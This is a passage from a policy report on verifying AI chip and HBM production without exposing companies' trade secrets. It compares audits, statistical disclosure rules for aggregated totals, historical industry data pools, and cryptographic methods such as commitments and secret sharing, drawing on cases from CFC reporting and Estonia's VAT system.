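The rule for testing laboratories shows that Washington prefers an American company working on American soil. Beijing would have no reason to accept such an auditor for a treaty, and Washington would be just as wary of a Chinese firm. Carlson and Huneke cite a US government warning that audits, including third-party audits, may not be a credible source of information about forced labour in Xinjiang, and they expect officials to have the same doubts about export-control audits. China also restricts its citizens, even those abroad, from helping foreign governments enforce their rules, so a Chinese employee of an international firm might be unable to take part.

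The large international accounting firms are less neutral than they look, because their Chinese branches are administratively separate from the rest of the firm. A testing company from a third country, such as the Swiss company SGS, might be more acceptable. But such companies do business in both China and the United States, and either government could threaten that business to influence a finding.

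Each government could instead appoint its own audit firm from a list that the other had approved, and both firms would examine the same records. If both reported "balanced", neither government would have to trust the other's auditor. If they disagreed, the firms could retest the disputed wafers together. TSMC would like this arrangement least, because a firm chosen by Beijing would learn its yields. Taiwan's government would probably refuse to let that firm in. An audit covering only the United States and its partners would avoid this problem, but China would have to take the result on trust.

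## Could companies report only totals?

Aggregated reporting would give a verifier some figures of its own, which an auditor's finding alone does not. Companies would supply totals over several companies, products or months and withhold the individual figures. Statistical offices publish most business data this way, and they have exact rules for deciding when a total reveals too much about one company.

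If only totals were reported, someone would still have to add up the companies' figures. World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), a non-profit organisation with four decades of pooled chip sales data, leaves this to outside agents who work to accountants' standards. According to WSTS's *Information Management*, the agents combine the members' figures, and WSTS never receives any single company's revenue. Chipmakers could report production in the same way. This would cost less than an audit because the agent would not visit any factories, but the totals would be only as accurate as the companies' declarations.

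### When a total exposes a company

Linehan and Dineen's *CSO Best Practice for Statistical Disclosure Control of Tabular Data*, written for Ireland's Central Statistics Office, gives the example of a country with two uranium mining companies. If the office publishes the industry's total revenue, each company can subtract its own revenue to find its rival's. With three companies, each can find only the combined revenue of the other two.

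The usual minimum number of contributors to a total is three, according to sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a chapter of the *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* by Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2025). Linehan and Dineen note that business statisticians often use five. But a minimum doesn't protect a contributor that is far bigger than the others. In one of the chapter's examples, one mining company earns 99 per cent of a region's mining turnover and 50 tiny ones earn the rest, so the total is almost exactly the big company's figure.

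Statistical offices therefore also test how concentrated a total is. A dominance rule blocks publication when the few largest companies contribute more than a set share. A limit of 70 per cent for the three largest is not uncommon, according to τ-Argus' *Producing Safe Tables*, which documents software for protecting tables. sdcTools recommends the p% rule instead, because a dominance rule for the two largest companies tends to block some totals that are safe. Under the p% rule, a total is unsafe if:

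**total − largest contribution − second-largest contribution < p% of the largest contribution**

The office chooses p. The rule treats the second-largest company as the greatest threat to the leader's confidentiality, because it can subtract more from the total than any other rival when estimating the leader's figure. Its estimate is uncertain only because the total also includes the smaller companies' contributions.

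Suppose three memory makers ship 168,000 HBM stacks in a month, the number the packaging firm needed in the earlier example. Maker A ships 100,000, B ships 45,000 and C ships 23,000 (these figures are also invented). If the total is published, B can subtract its own shipments and work out that A shipped at most 123,000, which is 23 per cent above the actual figure. If the office has set p at 15, it requires a margin of at least 15 per cent, so it publishes the total, but if it has set p at 25, it withholds the total.

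| Rule | Result for the total of 168,000 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| At least three contributors | Safe | There are three |
| At least five contributors | Unsafe | There are three |
| Two largest at most 80% | Unsafe | They ship 86% |
| Three largest at most 70% | Unsafe | They ship everything |
| p% rule, p = 15 | Safe | C ships 23% as much as A |
| p% rule, p = 25 | Unsafe | C ships 23% as much as A |

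The pass at p = 15 protects A less if B knows p, and according to sdcTools it is essential to keep p secret. If B knows that p is 15 and that it is the second-largest maker, it can infer from the total's publication that C shipped at least 15 per cent as much as A. Since A and C shipped 123,000 between them, A can have shipped no more than about 107,000. This cuts the error in B's estimate of A's shipments from 23 per cent to 7 per cent. Governments would find it hard to keep p secret if they had negotiated it in a treaty with the industry's help.

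Rivals already have some idea of each other's size. If B could estimate C's shipments to within 50 per cent, or 11,500 stacks, it could use the total to work out A's to within 11,500 as well. That is within 15 per cent of A's true figure, so the total would fail a stricter version of the rule that allows for what rivals already know.

B and C together can calculate A's figure exactly. An adviser who worked for both could do the same without any collusion between them, and so could anyone if both companies published their shipments. Two of the three real HBM makers are South Korean, so if South Korea's government required both to report their shipments, it could subtract them from the world total to find those of Micron, the American maker. A version of the p% rule guards against two companies combining their figures, but no total from only three companies can pass it.

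Statistical offices can still publish an unsafe total if the companies at risk agree. With A's consent, the office would only have to protect B and C. A could work out that B shipped at most 68,000 stacks, which is 51 per cent above the true number, so the total would pass even at p = 25. A government could make this consent a condition of an export licence, much as the US foundry rule requires designers to agree to quarterly reports.

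Publishing a total for advanced logic chips would require consent. If TSMC had its 90 per cent of the market and two other foundries had 7 and 3 per cent, the total would fail the p-percent rule at any p above 3.3. Anyone who treated the total as TSMC's own output would overestimate that output by only 11 per cent. Adding phone processors and other advanced chips to the total would hardly help, since TSMC makes most of those as well.

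### Blurring the total

An agent could make the totals safer by publishing them late or in less detail, but either would also make them less useful to a verifier.

A six-month delay would remove much of the harm from disclosing figures on capacity and orders. B would still learn that A had shipped at most 123,000 stacks in a given month, but only six months later. The delay would also let stolen accelerators run for half a year before the verifier saw a gap.

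Reporting quarterly instead of monthly hides the month in which a production line had trouble. It doesn't reduce dominance, because if all three makers ship three times as much, C still ships 23 per cent as much as A. But it helps the verifier a little, since fewer shipments straddle the end of a period.

Rounding works better. At p = 25, the HBM total fails by 2,000 stacks because the rule requires a margin of 25,000 and C provides only 23,000. If the agent rounds the total to the nearest 5,000, it publishes 170,000, and the true total could be anywhere from 167,500 to 172,500. B can then conclude only that A shipped at most 127,500, so the total passes. But B and C together could still place A's figure between 99,500 and 104,500. The packaging firms' total would need the same rounding, and at worst the two roundings could hide a gap of almost 5,000 stacks in a month, enough for more than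 600 accelerators.

A range conceals more than an exact total. If the agent reported only that shipments were between 100,000 and 200,000 stacks, B would learn very little about A. But 68,000 stacks, enough for 8,500 accelerators, could go missing on the way to the packaging firms, and the number received would still fall within the range. Chemical inspectors can accept ranges like this from some plants because they don't need an exact count.

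Companies could also report computing power instead of units. A total of 2.3 million H100-equivalents might be 2.3 million H100s or a million of Google's TPUv7 chips, so it would hide the product mix. A government enforcing a limit on computing power would want this figure. However, foundries ship dies and memory makers ship stacks, so a verifier couldn't check the total against their shipments without knowing how many of each chip it included. The total would also reveal a good deal about Nvidia, because it is the dominant designer.

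A company that reports only a ratio can keep the amounts completely hidden. The ratio could show that the company had stayed within a limit such as the 50 per cent cap on H200 exports to China, but it cannot show whether any chips are missing.

### Gaps that cancel out

Even exact totals can match when chips have gone missing. Suppose somebody diverts 12,000 of A's stacks on the way to the packaging firms, enough for 1,500 accelerators. In the same month, 12,000 stacks that C shipped late in the previous month arrive:

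| Maker | Stacks shipped | Stacks received | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 | 88,000 | 12,000 missing |
| B | 45,000 | 45,000 | 0 |
| C | 23,000 | 35,000 | 12,000 extra |
| Total | 168,000 | 168,000 | 0 |

A verifier with the figures for each maker would question A's shipments at once, but one with only the totals would see nothing wrong this month. If it kept a running balance, it would find that, since the start of the previous month, the packaging firms had received 12,000 fewer stacks than the makers had shipped. But the companies could say that those stacks were still in transit, and the verifier would not know whose deliveries to check.

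The verifier could ask for smaller totals to locate the gap, but each new breakdown makes it easier to identify a company. Suppose A and B are South Korean and C is American. If the agent publishes the world total of 168,000 and a South Korean total of 145,000, anyone can subtract to find C's 23,000, even if C's own line is blank. The agent would have to withhold the South Korean total as well, which statisticians call secondary suppression. A verifier would want breakdowns by buyer, product and month, and most of them would cover only one or two companies.

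Totals could still serve as a first check. The verifier would compare them every month and demand individual records only if the running gap passed an agreed limit, so honest companies would normally reveal much less than in an audit. But this would not catch a foundry that misreported its yield, because its declared output would still match the packaging firm's receipts.

### What happened to the chip industry's pools

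Chipmakers used to pool their capacity figures as well as their sales. The Semiconductor International Capacity Statistics (SICAS) programme published quarterly totals of how many wafers factories could process and how much of that capacity was in use. It covered 88 per cent of world capacity when the reports began in the 1990s and 70 per cent by early 2011, according to EE Times' *SIA pulls plug on fab capacity report* (2012). TSMC, its smaller Taiwanese rival UMC and the memory maker Nanya then left, which cut coverage to 57 per cent. The programme ended with the report for the last quarter of 2011.

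TSMC told EE Times that it had left the survey because it considered detailed capacity figures, such as those for each process node, to be trade secrets. UMC left after TSMC. Its spokesman explained that UMC would have been the only Taiwanese foundry in the survey, and the results "would have reflected a data pool of one". Without TSMC's data, the totals would no longer have hidden UMC's own figures.

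Outsiders could recover some of the missing data, because TSMC and UMC still published their overall capacity in their quarterly results. Design & Reuse's *IC capacity utilization declined in 3Q 2011* (2011) explains that adding this capacity to the remaining SICAS data gave a total for integrated circuits that was more comparable with earlier totals. But comparisons with earlier quarters were no longer valid in most of the more detailed categories. A verifier would have needed those details most, because a foundry's overall capacity is a poor guide to how many AI chips it can make.

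The sales pool nearly collapsed in a similar way. AMD left WSTS in late 2011, and Intel confirmed in February 2012 that it had left too, according to EE Times' *Intel, AMD pull out of WSTS*. Intel said only that WSTS was "no longer a fit for us", and AMD said only that it had reviewed its memberships. Most observers looked for the reason in the microprocessor market. Intel had more than 80 per cent of that market and AMD had most of the rest, so while both reported, each could estimate the other's sales by subtracting its own from the total. After AMD left, the pooled figure would have been almost entirely Intel's. Bill McClean, president of the market research firm IC Insights, said that without the two companies the microprocessor data would be "pure guessing".

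WSTS had solved this problem in 2004, when Xilinx and Altera together had more than 90 per cent of the market for programmable logic chips. It answered their concerns by merging that category with another kind of logic chip. EE Times' *SIA committed to data programs, says chief* reports that the president of the Semiconductor Industry Association hoped for something similar in 2012, and McClean suggested merging two or three categories to win back at least Intel. As of March 2026, WSTS's *Member Companies* listed neither Intel nor AMD.

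WSTS survived the departures, which one analyst had feared could end it as a source of monthly sales data. Industry bodies still rely on its totals. In a statement, the World Semiconductor Council used them to put global chip sales in 2025 at $795.6 billion (WSC, 2026). WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market records exceptional growth in Q2 2026* (2026) reports $702 billion for the first half of 2026 alone, with memory sales up 305 per cent on a year earlier.

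However, almost no AI processor companies contribute to WSTS's totals. Nvidia, Broadcom and TSMC are also missing from the March 2026 list. (The Taiwan Semiconductor Co. that does appear is a different company.) WSTS fills such gaps with estimates, according to its *Basic Principles of Data Collection and Report Generation*, but a verifier could get estimates from Epoch AI instead. Reporting totals is more promising for memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are all members and already send their revenue to WSTS's agents, so they could report HBM stacks the same way, although the total would still have only three contributors.

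Members report to WSTS because they receive its data in return, which covers more than 150 products in four regions and shows them how their markets are doing. A company that makes most of the sales in its market learns little from the totals, and they reveal roughly how much it sold. Large companies had been staying out even before 2012. Semico Research's *Intel Leaves WSTS* lists Qualcomm, Broadcom, Apple and Altera as non-members, and estimates that these four, together with Intel and AMD, had more than a quarter of the world's chip revenue.

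The chip industry has a collective interest in good totals, but that interest did not keep Intel in WSTS. Without WSTS figures, the American industry would have had "virtually no ammunition" in the trade dispute with Japan in the 1980s and early 1990s, according to EE Times' *Why it's wrong for Intel and AMD to abandon WSTS*.

Suppliers further up the chain still pool their figures. SEMI, the trade association for chipmaking suppliers, collects confidential data on equipment, silicon wafers, gases and other materials, and says most of its programmes cover over 80 per cent of the industry. It lists no such programme for factory capacity or chip output. For capacity, it instead sells the *World Fab Forecast*, a database that gives the planned capacity, product type and process node of individual factories belonging to TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix and many others. Outsiders therefore still published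 detailed estimates of TSMC's capacity after it withdrew from SICAS, though TSMC no longer had to supply the data.

### CFC makers and their accountant

Makers of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and aerosol gases that damage the ozone layer, pooled their production figures for much longer. Atmospheric scientists needed to know how much CFC the world had made, but the companies did not want to show each other their output. The main American trade body had an accounting firm collect the figures and publish annual totals for each chemical, with sales broken down by use. The Chemical Manufacturers Association's *1981 World Production and Sales of Fluorocarbons FC-11 and FC-12* (1982) lists 20 reporting companies from North America, Europe, Japan and Australia, some of which also reported for subsidiaries elsewhere.

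With so many contributors, the totals protected each company's figures better than an HBM total could, although the largest company's figures may still have been easy to estimate. The accountants said they had not tried to verify what the companies told them. They also had to guess at production outside the pool. Soviet output had grown by 18 per cent a year between 1968 and 1975, so they assumed it had kept growing at that rate. They put Eastern Europe at 15 per cent of the Soviet figure and China at zero.

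These guesses became more important as the reporting companies' share of world output fell. By the accountants' figures, the companies made 93.5 per cent of the world's CFC-12 in 1974 but only 78 per cent in 1981. For CFC-11, their share fell from 98 to 92.5 per cent. Estimated world output of CFC-12 rose by 35 million pounds in 1981, and more than 32 million of that came from assumed growth in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. A chip pool's share of world output could fall in the same way if production grew in countries whose companies did not report.

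A later reader could easily overlook the missing producers. *Annual Global Fluorocarbon Production*, from AFEAS, the industry programme that continued the series, gives 351,308 tonnes of CFC-12 for 1981. That figure covers only the reporting companies. The accountants estimated world production at about 449,000 tonnes.

AFEAS's figure for CFC-11 fell from 382,050 tonnes in 1987 to 9,900 in 2000, mainly because the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, was ending production in rich countries. Developing countries could keep producing it until 2010, and Chinese and Indian makers had not been among the reporting companies in 1981. The pooled figures were therefore least informative about the countries where production was still legal.

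CFCs escape into the air, so scientists could also check for undeclared production by measuring the atmosphere, which would not work for chips. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although governments were declaring almost no production, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. *F Gases at the Fenceline* (2023), by the campaign group the Environmental Investigation Agency, argues that more targeted monitoring could have revealed the problem earlier, and blames poor transparency about production for part of the delay.

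The United States no longer relies on unverified figures for hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many CFCs. Every year, companies that make, import or export HFCs must have an independent accountant check their reports to the government, according to guidance from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024). Each company arranges its own audit, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there.

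## Could the figures be reconciled without anyone seeing them?

The accountants who added up CFC production saw every company's output, and so would anyone who added up chipmakers' figures. Secure computation could remove the need for such a person. It uses cryptography to let several parties compute a result from their data without showing the data to each other. A chip verifier would need four tools: commitments, commitments that it can add together, secret sharing and private matching.

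### Locking a figure in

A commitment works like a sealed envelope. The company hands it to the verifier, who can't read the number inside, and the company can't change the number afterwards.

The simplest kind uses a hash function, a public procedure that turns any message into a short string of characters. The same message always gives the same string, but nobody can feasibly recover the message from its string, or find two messages with the same string. The foundry hashes its figure and sends the verifier the result. If the foundry later reveals the figure, the verifier hashes it and compares the two strings.

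Production figures need extra protection because they are easy to guess. A verifier who knows that a foundry shipped fewer than 100,000 dies can hash every number up to 100,000 in under a second and see which one matches the foundry's hash. The foundry therefore appends a long random number to the figure before hashing it, and reveals both when it opens the commitment. *OreProof* (Hrabar, Arshadi Soufiani and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of guessing among the remaining risks of its gold-tracing system.

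One commitment can also cover thousands of records. To build a Merkle tree, the foundry hashes each wafer's test results, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until only one hash is left. For 1,000 wafers, this takes ten rounds. The verifier receives only the final hash. To reveal one wafer's results later, the foundry supplies them with ten other hashes, which let the verifier recompute the final hash without seeing the results for the other 999 wafers. A foundry could send the final hash first and reveal results only after the verifier has chosen which wafers to check.

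Merkle trees would also strengthen ordinary spot checks. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, national authorities hold the complete sales records and international inspectors may check only limited samples. If the authorities had committed to all the records beforehand, nobody could alter them after learning which samples the inspectors wanted.

### Adding locked figures

A verifier cannot add up ordinary hashes, but it can add up Pedersen commitments, which have this formula:

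**C = g^m × h^r mod p**

Here m is the secret figure, r is a random number, and g, h and p are public numbers. "Mod p" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by p, a very large prime number. If a foundry commits to two shipments, a and b, with random numbers r and s, anyone can multiply the commitments:

**(g^a × h^r) × (g^b × h^s) = g^(a+b) × h^(r+s) mod p**

The result is a commitment to the sum of the two shipments, although neither shipment is visible. Dividing one commitment by the other gives a commitment to the difference. In this example p is 23, g is 2 and h is 3:

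| Secret figure | Random number | Calculation | Commitment (remainder after dividing by 23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 2³ × 3⁴ = 648 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 2⁵ × 3² = 288 | 12 |
| 8 | 6 | 2⁸ × 3⁶ = 186,624 | 2 |

Multiplying the first two commitments gives 48, which also leaves a remainder of 2.

The commitment 4 could also contain the figure 5 with the random number 1, because 2⁵ × 3 is 96, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 23. An outsider who sees the 4 therefore can't tell which figure is inside, however much computing power it has. With numbers this small, the company could find the second answer too, and later claim that it had committed to 5. With a prime hundreds of digits long, it could not feasibly do so unless it knew which power of g equals h. Someone who managed to calculate that power years later might be able to falsify an unopened commitment, but still could not read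 an old yield.

In *PrivChain* (Malik, Dedeoglu and colleagues, 2021), a trusted third party chooses g and h for a system that traces wine. Two rival governments could instead derive h by hashing a phrase they had agreed on, so that neither would know what power of g equals h.

Pedersen commitments have a loophole because the powers wrap round like the hours on a clock, so a very large number can have the same effect as a negative one. In the example above they wrap at 11, so 8 has the same effect as −3. A company could therefore cancel 3,000 real dies by entering a large number equivalent to −3,000.

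A range proof closes this loophole by showing that a committed figure lies between two limits without revealing it. One method is to write the figure in binary, commit to each digit separately and prove that every digit is 0 or 1. With 16 digits, the figure must be between 0 and 65,535. The verifier can combine the commitments to confirm that the digits make up the original figure. A range proof is a kind of zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.

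### Splitting figures into shares

Secret sharing splits a figure into random-looking parts that are useless individually. Suppose three memory makers ship 5, 3 and 2 stacks and want to know only the total. Each splits its figure into three numbers that add up to it, keeping only the last two digits of any sum. Maker A, for example, splits 5 into 62, 70 and 73, which add up to 205. Each maker sends one part to each of three servers:

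| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Last two digits of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker A | 62 | 70 | 73 | 05 |
| Maker B | 17 | 40 | 46 | 03 |
| Maker C | 95 | 33 | 74 | 02 |
| Last two digits of the column | 74 | 43 | 93 | 10 |

The servers publish only the numbers in the last row, which add up to 210 and so give the total of 10. Server 1 received 62 from maker A, but without the other two parts, A's figure could still be anything from 0 to 99. Real systems work the same way with much larger numbers.

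*Conclave* (Volgushev, Schwarzkopf et al., 2019) explains that each server can add shares by itself, but that the servers have to exchange messages to multiply. Comparing two secret numbers also takes several rounds of messages. These exchanges make secure computation slow on large datasets, but a monthly balance needs only a few figures from each company.

### Matching serial numbers

Two companies can also compare lists without showing them to each other. Suppose a foundry lists the serial numbers of the wafers it shipped, and a packaging firm lists those it received. Hashing the lists would not hide them, because serial numbers usually follow a pattern and are easy to guess. Instead, the companies use two secret keys:

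1. Each company converts its serial numbers into large numbers by an agreed method and raises them to a secret power.
2. The companies exchange the results, and each raises the other's numbers to its own secret power.
3. A wafer on both lists now has the same value on both, because the order of the two powers makes no difference.
4. The companies count the matching values. If they shuffle the lists first, they learn only how many wafers match, not which ones.

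Matching identifiers would catch a missing shipment even if a late one happened to restore the total. This works well for wafers, which normally carry an engraved identifier, but is harder once the packaging firm has cut them into dies. The firm then has to record which wafer and position each die came from, or read an identifier stored in the die itself. Matching would not reveal a wafer that both companies left off their lists.

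### A test with only one answer

Together, these tools can compare a foundry's shipments with a packaging firm's receipts. Suppose the foundry shipped 42,000 dies, as in the earlier example, but the packaging firm received 41,400. The gap is 600 dies, or 1.4 per cent.

1. The companies and the verifier agree on the period, on what counts as a shipped or received die, and on a tolerance of 1 per cent.
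2. The foundry commits to 42,000 and the packaging firm to 41,400. Each sends the verifier its commitment with a range proof.
3. From the two commitments, the verifier calculates a third, which contains **100 × dies received − 99 × dies shipped**. This is zero or more if the shortfall is within 1 per cent.
4. The companies split their figures and random numbers into shares and send them to three servers. The servers jointly try to produce a range proof that the third figure is not negative.
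5. The third figure is 4,140,000 − 4,158,000 = −18,000, so the servers can't produce the proof. The verifier receives only the word "fail".

A similar test in the other direction would show if a packaging firm had received more dies than the foundry declared. The companies usually know from delivery notes what passed between them, so this small version mainly hides their figures from the verifier. A larger version, with several foundries and memory makers, would also hide each company's figures from its competitors.

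If the test fails, the verifier needs to find where the gap arose. Suppose the foundry had also committed to each of 40 shipments of 1,050 dies. The verifier can multiply the 40 commitments to confirm that the shipments add up to the declared total, then repeat the test for each shipment. If the whole gap arose in one shipment, the companies need to open only that one, and the other 39 stay hidden.

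### False figures that balance

The test shows whether two figures agree, but both can be false. A foundry that made 45,000 good dies can commit to 42,000, ship 42,000 to the declared packaging firm and keep the other 3,000. The packaging firm truthfully commits to 42,000, and the test passes. Volgushev and colleagues assume that everyone, even a participant trying to spy on the others, submits valid data. A verifier can't assume this, because it is looking for false data.

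The verifier therefore needs physical evidence from the factory that does not depend on the company's word. A count of wafer starts would reveal undeclared batches, but not the 3,000 dies, which came from declared wafers.

Logs from the testing machines would be more useful. Each machine could sign its results with a secret key sealed inside it, so that staff could not later change a pass to a failure. Malik and colleagues use signed data in a similar way, and have to assume that nobody can tamper with the GPS device that records where the grapes grew. A foundry has more opportunities to cheat, because its engineers could load a test program that fails good dies, or use a machine that the verifier doesn't know about.

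The encrypted test can include memory purchases. The declared 42,000 dies need 168,000 HBM stacks, but if someone also packaged the hidden dies, the memory makers would have shipped 180,000. The verifier could compare commitments to the two figures and receive a "fail" without learning either. The diverter could avoid detection by storing the dies unpackaged or finding undeclared memory, and the test would not work if a memory maker also lied.

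Random counts are the most direct way to check the committed figures against actual production. The verifier or an independent auditor would retest a few randomly chosen wafers, as with the mailbox described earlier, and the commitments would keep the other wafers' yields hidden.

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) relies on a different anchor, the databases that the United States and Russia already use to manage their warheads. It argues that both countries keep these accurate because a false entry could lead to a lost weapon and foreign intelligence might notice the discrepancy. Part of this argument applies to a foundry, because its engineers need true yields to fix problems. The verifier should therefore take commitments every day from the system that runs the factory, not from a report prepared later. But foreign intelligence is much less likely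 to notice a missing box of dies than a moving warhead.

### What "pass" and "fail" reveal

A single pass or fail reveals very little, but a verifier that can choose the tolerance can find the exact gap. If a foundry declared 42,000 dies, the verifier first asks whether the gap is at most 21,000, then 10,500, then 5,250, halving the range of possibilities each time. Sixteen answers are always enough, because 2¹⁶ is 65,536, which is more than the number of possible gaps. The verifier would then know that 600 dies were missing, and it could calculate either company's figure if it had learned the other elsewhere.

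The remedy is to fix the tolerance in the agreement and allow one test per period. The servers can enforce this if different organisations run them. Bogdanov, Jõemets and colleagues rely on the same protection in *How the Estonian Tax and Customs Board Evaluated a Tax Fraud Detection System*. The tax board would have needed many queries to extract a company's data, and the other organisations running the servers could have blocked those queries.

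A fixed tolerance also lets someone steal just under 1 per cent of the dies each month. With monthly figures like those in the example, that would be 420 dies a month, or 5,040 a year, enough for 2,520 accelerators. Because the commitments can be added, the verifier could also test the year's total against a tighter limit. At 0.1 per cent, the largest gap that would pass is 504 dies, but honest counting errors would also have to stay within that limit.

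The pattern of declarations can also reveal secrets. Hrabar and colleagues warn that outsiders might infer them from timing, batch sizes or shipping patterns. If a foundry submitted one commitment per shipment, a rival with access to the commitments could see when business was slow. The foundry could prevent this by submitting the same number every day and filling the gaps with commitments to zero, which look the same as the rest.

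Encryption also can't protect what rivals can work out from a published total, such as that of the three memory makers.

### Who runs the servers?

Secret sharing protects data only if the server operators do not pool their shares. Fabianek, Krenn and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Computation and Trustless Data Intermediaries in Data Spaces*, say this assumption makes the technology hard to deploy. Polychroniadou, Asharov and colleagues (2023), in *Prime Match*, object to some multi-server designs because customers have no clear way to stop the servers from colluding.

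In the chip example, the foundry, the packaging firm and the verifier could each run one server. *Secure Multi-Party Computation for Inter-Organizational Process Mining* (Elkoumy, Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar arrangement, in which an airline and an airport's ground handler analyse their combined records with the help of a third server. The method needs a majority of the servers to be honest, so if a foundry used it, the packaging firm and the verifier could together read its figures.

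Other methods keep the data secret as long as one server is honest, so the foundry would have to trust only its own. They are slower, and so are methods that protect against operators who break the rules instead of just spying. Volgushev and colleagues report that protecting against rule-breaking takes at least seven times as much computing overhead as protecting against spying alone. For a few dozen figures a month, a verifier could easily handle the extra computing. One company could still stop the calculation by switching off its server, so the agreement would have to treat a missing answer as a failure.

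Secure hardware could do the calculation faster, inside a sealed part of a processor that even the computer's owner can't read. Fabianek and colleagues point out that everyone would then have to trust the processor's manufacturer. This is awkward for a check on chipmakers, because the manufacturer might be a company under inspection or one of its customers.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a way to reduce this dependence when checking how data centres use their chips. The data centre would give the verifier only signed hashes of its records. The verifier could later pick some of these hashes at random, and the data centre would have to enter the matching records into a secure evaluation environment. Repeated calculations and physical monitoring would protect this environment, so neither side would have to trust a particular digital device.

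Collusion between the companies is harder to prevent. If the foundry sent the packaging firm 45,000 dies and both committed to 42,000, their figures would match. TSMC could do this alone when it makes and packages the same chip, so the memory makers' figures and random counts would still be essential.

### Estonia's invoices

Estonia came close to using secure computation for reconciliation on a national scale. In 2013 its tax board estimated that it was losing more than €220 million a year in unpaid value-added tax (VAT). Some companies were hiding sales to other businesses. To find these sales, the board had to compare the sellers' records with the buyers'. It estimated that checking one year's suspicious transactions by its existing methods would take 11 years.

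Estonia's parliament passed a law requiring companies to declare their invoices for every business partner they traded more than €1,000 with in a month. The Estonian Traders Association feared that a tax official could copy the database and use it in a later job. In December 2013 the president vetoed the law, objecting to "a database containing almost all of Estonia's business secrets".

Cybernetica, an Estonian technology company, then built a prototype that could compare the invoices without reading them. Each company would split its data into shares for three servers, run by the tax board, the Traders Association and a government agency that manages public registers. The system would add up what company X said it had sold to company Y, and what Y said it had bought from X. If Y reported buying more than X reported selling, the system would flag Y as a risk. The tax board would see the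 risk scores and could request the records of suspicious companies, while the other companies' invoices stayed encrypted.

The tax board expected 80,000 companies to submit 50 million transactions a month. Bogdanov and colleagues, who worked at Cybernetica, estimated from smaller tests that the prototype could process a month's transactions in ten days on hardware costing about €20,000. The board was not worried about the cost, but ten days was longer than the three it already took to process VAT returns.

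Later versions were much faster. Siim, in *Sharemind*, a presentation named after Cybernetica's secure computation system, reports these tests on rented cloud servers:

| Location of the servers | Transactions | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One region | 100 million | 2 hours 48 minutes | $126 |
| Two European regions | 100 million | 5 hours 5 minutes | $223 |
| Two American regions and one European | 50 million | 8 hours 53 minutes | $150 |

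Technical problems stopped the largest transatlantic test, and the researchers couldn't afford to repeat it. All the servers belonged to Amazon, although a real system should use three separate providers. The fast version relied on the assumption that nobody could identify a company from its number of business partners. That is reasonable for 80,000 Estonian companies, but only three companies make HBM. A chip verifier would need a slower version without this assumption, and could tolerate the lower speed because it would have far fewer records.

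Estonia nevertheless collected the invoices unencrypted. Parliament revised the law to meet objections, partly by giving companies more time to prepare, and the president let it pass. The tax board continued building an ordinary database, which was due to start in late 2014. The board's experts had accepted that the prototype was more secure than existing technology, but their main objection was that they would have to show their fraud-detection methods to the organisations running the other servers. Cybernetica's *Easily Discover Tax and VAT Fraud with Sharemind Technologies* adds that buying, running and maintaining hardware in the public sector can cost more than the system is worth.

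The tax board could do without encryption because the law gave it the data. A chip verifier would find it harder to do without encryption if TSMC or Taiwan refused to hand over the figures. The verifier's rules could be public, because a 1 per cent tolerance works even if everyone knows it, though the verifier might want to keep some of its methods for spotting fraud secret.

Under VAT, a buyer reports its purchases to reclaim the tax on them, which exposes a seller that hid the sale. Chip production lacks this check, because when a foundry sells hidden dies to a smuggler, neither of them wants to report the deal.

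### Systems in regular use

Estonia has used secure computation for other purposes. *Deploying secure multi-party computation for financial data analysis* (Bogdanov, Talviste and Willemson, 2011) describes a system that pooled the financial figures of a group of Estonian IT companies. It was the first to do such a calculation over the internet with servers in different places. According to Cybernetica's *Analyse and Process Encrypted Data Anonymously*, chief executives could see how their company compared with others without anyone disclosing trade secrets. Users said the protection was enough for them to submit sensitive data.

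*Students and Taxes* (Bogdanov, Kamm and colleagues, 2016) describes the largest Estonian project, which compared ten million tax records with half a million education records to find out whether students who worked were less likely to graduate on time. Before the project began, according to Siim, Estonia's data protection agency decided that the country's personal data law did not apply because the technology protected the data so well. The tax board audited the code before uploading its records. A chipmaker might similarly argue that giving a verifier encrypted figures does not break its confidentiality agreements, but courts have not yet ruled on this, and a cautious foundry would still ask Nvidia for permission.

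The Boston Women's Workforce Council worked with Boston University to measure the gender pay gap across local employers. The employers split their payroll figures so that neither organisation could read them on its own, and the council published only combined results. More than 100 employers took part in 2017. The method kept their figures private but could not show whether they were true. An employer had little reason to lie, since nobody would learn its individual result, whereas a chipmaker could lose a great deal by honestly reporting that dies were missing.

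J.P. Morgan has used Prime Match since September 2021 to find clients who want to buy and sell the same shares. Clients worry that other traders will move the price against them if their plans leak. The system therefore compares encrypted orders and reveals nothing about a share unless it finds a match. It can process about ten different shares per second, and clients can use it in a web browser.

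When two orders match, Prime Match reveals the smaller quantity, because that is how many shares the clients can trade. The same calculation would be a poor choice for chips, because if a foundry shipped 42,000 dies and a packaging firm received 41,400, it would reveal the 41,400. J.P. Morgan's version for several clients also assumes that the bank follows the rules. Polychroniadou and colleagues consider this reasonable because the bank is heavily regulated and would not risk its reputation, but the United States and China would not trust each other on those grounds.

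### Declarations that stay sealed

Researchers have designed similar systems for arms control, where states fear that a full declaration would help an enemy. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) considers how North Korea could declare its nuclear sites without giving the United States a list of targets.

North Korea would cover a map of the country with 151,200 points, each with an entry in a Merkle tree. The entry would describe the site at that location or record that there was none. At the start of talks, North Korea would hand over only the last hash, which would fit on a piece of paper. It would then reveal one site at a time as the talks progressed, and inspectors would visit each to check the entry. If the Americans suspected a hidden site, they could name its location, and North Korea would have to prove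 whether it had declared the site. An undeclared site would lead to a special inspection.

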